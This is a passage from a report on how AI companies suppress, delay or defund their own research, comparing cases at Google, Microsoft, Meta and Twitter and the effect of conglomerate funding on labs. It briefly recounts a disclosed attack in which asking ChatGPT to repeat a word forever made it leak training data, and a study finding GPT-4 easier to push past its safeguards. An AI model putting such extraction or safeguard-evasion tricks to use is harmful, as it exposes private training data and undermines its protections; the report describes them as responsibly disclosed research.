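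The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports that Meta cut a further 8,000 or so jobs across the company in spring 2026, 10% of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 people. It also reorganised its AI research division again. Stan's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026) reports that Meta then explored shrinking some teams by up to 60%, but cancelled a second round of layoffs after its AI agents performed worse than it had hoped. FAIR still exists, but Meta hasn't published enough about its staff or computing power to show how much of the old lab remains.

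### Which cases fit which mechanism?

| Case | Best fit | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Google's edits to three papers, 2020 | Suppression | Google still published the main result of the most technical paper |
| Google's order to withdraw "Stochastic Parrots", 2020 | Suppression | Dean had a valid objection to one figure |
| Mitchell's dismissal, 2021 | Unclear | She had moved files outside the company |
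| Google's product-first rule, 2023 | Commercial secrecy | Google kept publishing some basic research |
| Google DeepMind's stricter review, 2025 | Commercial secrecy, with some suppression | The evidence of suppression comes from anonymous researchers |
| Microsoft's ethics and society team, 2022–23 | Change of budget | The team had criticised a product |
| Meta's Responsible AI team, 2023 | Change of budget | Most members kept jobs at Meta |
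| Meta's AI division, 2025 | Change of budget | FAIR also faced stricter review of its papers |

Suppressing, delaying and cutting research have different effects on what outsiders can learn. Suppose a firm carries out 20 studies of its chatbot, and 10 have favourable results. If it suppresses five of the 10 unfavourable ones, 67% of the published results are favourable instead of 50%. If it delays five studies regardless of their results, the published share should stay near 50%, but readers have to wait for some of the evidence. If it halves the budget and completes only 10 studies, the share should again be about 50%, but the other 10 studies are never done.

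Instead of suppressing an unwelcome result, a firm can avoid it by not studying the question. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have a financial incentive not to investigate problems that could reduce sales or lead to regulation. This may well matter more than the cases in the table, but it leaves no evidence such as a withdrawn paper or an angry email.

### Do the firms have good reasons?

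Some findings help attackers. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it reveal its training data. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, which is common practice in computer security. The delay protected users and still let everyone learn about the flaw. An embargo based on a paper's strategic value can last twice as long, and it doesn't depend on whether there is anything to fix. Google's change of "concerns" to "considerations" didn't make its users safer either. Security is also a weak reason to withhold most interpretability research, which Delaney and colleagues thought less useful to attackers.

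A firm may also say that it cut a safety team as part of general layoffs. Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts in January 2023, two months before it closed the ethics and society team. But the cuts affected less than 5% of its workforce, and the team had already lost about three-quarters of its members in the earlier reorganisation. The layoffs help explain why Microsoft was looking for savings, but not why it chose this team. Meta's October 2025 cuts were also selective. The division lost about one job in six, leaving just under 3,000 people, but TBD Lab lost none. General layoffs better explain Meta's cuts in spring 2026, which affected the whole company.

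The firms' best argument is that researchers may achieve more inside product units, as Google DeepMind's safety team did when it got its probes into Gemini. But Microsoft's ethics and society team already worked with product designers, so moving its members into product teams changed who managed them more than what they worked on. To show that the moves worked, Microsoft and Meta would have to say how many releases the reassigned staff changed or delayed before and after the moves. Neither has published such figures.

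### Unflattering results that firms did publish

Microsoft researchers have published findings that reflect badly on products the company sells, which suggests that firms don't routinely suppress bad news. *DecodingTrust*, a 2023 study by researchers at Microsoft and several universities, reported that GPT-4, which Microsoft was selling to its cloud customers, was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 to some prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Microsoft said it had checked that the problems didn't affect its current customer services. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work, and found that those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. That finding doesn't help Microsoft advertise its own AI assistant.

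OpenAI employees also co-wrote the paper that Google's lawyers edited. The experiments extracted training data from OpenAI's own GPT-2.

Perhaps firms tolerate reports of a general weakness more easily than a statement that could lead to a lawsuit. *DecodingTrust* describes a flaw in a kind of model, and competitors' models may share it. A sentence saying that Google's technology leaked copyrighted text would give a copyright holder something to quote in court. The edits Carlini described fit this explanation, since the lawyers removed legal claims and references to Google but left the experiments in place. But three edited papers are too few to establish a rule, and we can't tell from published studies how many similar ones a firm rejected.

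A firm's willingness to publish can also depend on who owns it. In 2021 Twitter published a study showing that its ranking algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning politicians in six of the seven countries examined. Twitter's machine learning ethics team had worked on the study. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and within days cut about half of its staff, including almost all of that team.

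### Does income from other businesses protect a lab?

A conglomerate can support a lab for years before the lab earns anything. In the 2010s, DeepMind's founders tried to leave Google with a $1 billion pledge from the investor Reid Hoffman, according to Sebastian Mallaby, Demis Hassabis's biographer. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports that lawyers and bankers worked on the plan for three years. DeepMind's British company lost £477 million in 2019, and at that rate the pledge would have covered less than two years of losses. Google's money gave DeepMind more security than independence would have, at least at first.

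DeepMind has reported profits since 2020, but it earned much of its revenue by selling services to other parts of Alphabet, according to Sifted, a news site about European technology. Because its main customer is its owner, DeepMind depends on Alphabet even when it reports a profit, and it has a strong reason to work on what Alphabet wants, which is now mostly Gemini.

Google DeepMind has kept its funding but lost some of its freedom to choose problems. Nolan cites a *Financial Times* report that the lab reassigned most of the scientists behind AlphaFold2, its system for predicting protein shapes, in the year to July 2026. Some went to Gemini projects and others to different areas of science. Thirteen of the 29 named authors have left the company. A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research lab were suddenly asked to build products.

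The parent company's income can also shrink or go to something else. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (July 2026) reported that Google's cash flow had just turned negative. Even a very profitable parent can close a lab or a team. Microsoft was making large profits when it shut its Silicon Valley lab during company-wide layoffs in 2014, and again when it closed its ethics and society team. Dwork and McSherry had developed differential privacy at the Silicon Valley lab. A frontier AI company without other income can also close a research team, as OpenAI did with its superalignment team.

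Income from a company's other businesses protects its research lab from running out of money better than from a change of strategy. It may even make cuts easier, because a firm that sells advertising or office software can close a research group without immediately losing revenue. Basic research is especially vulnerable to cuts, since its benefits come late and few customers would notice if it stopped.
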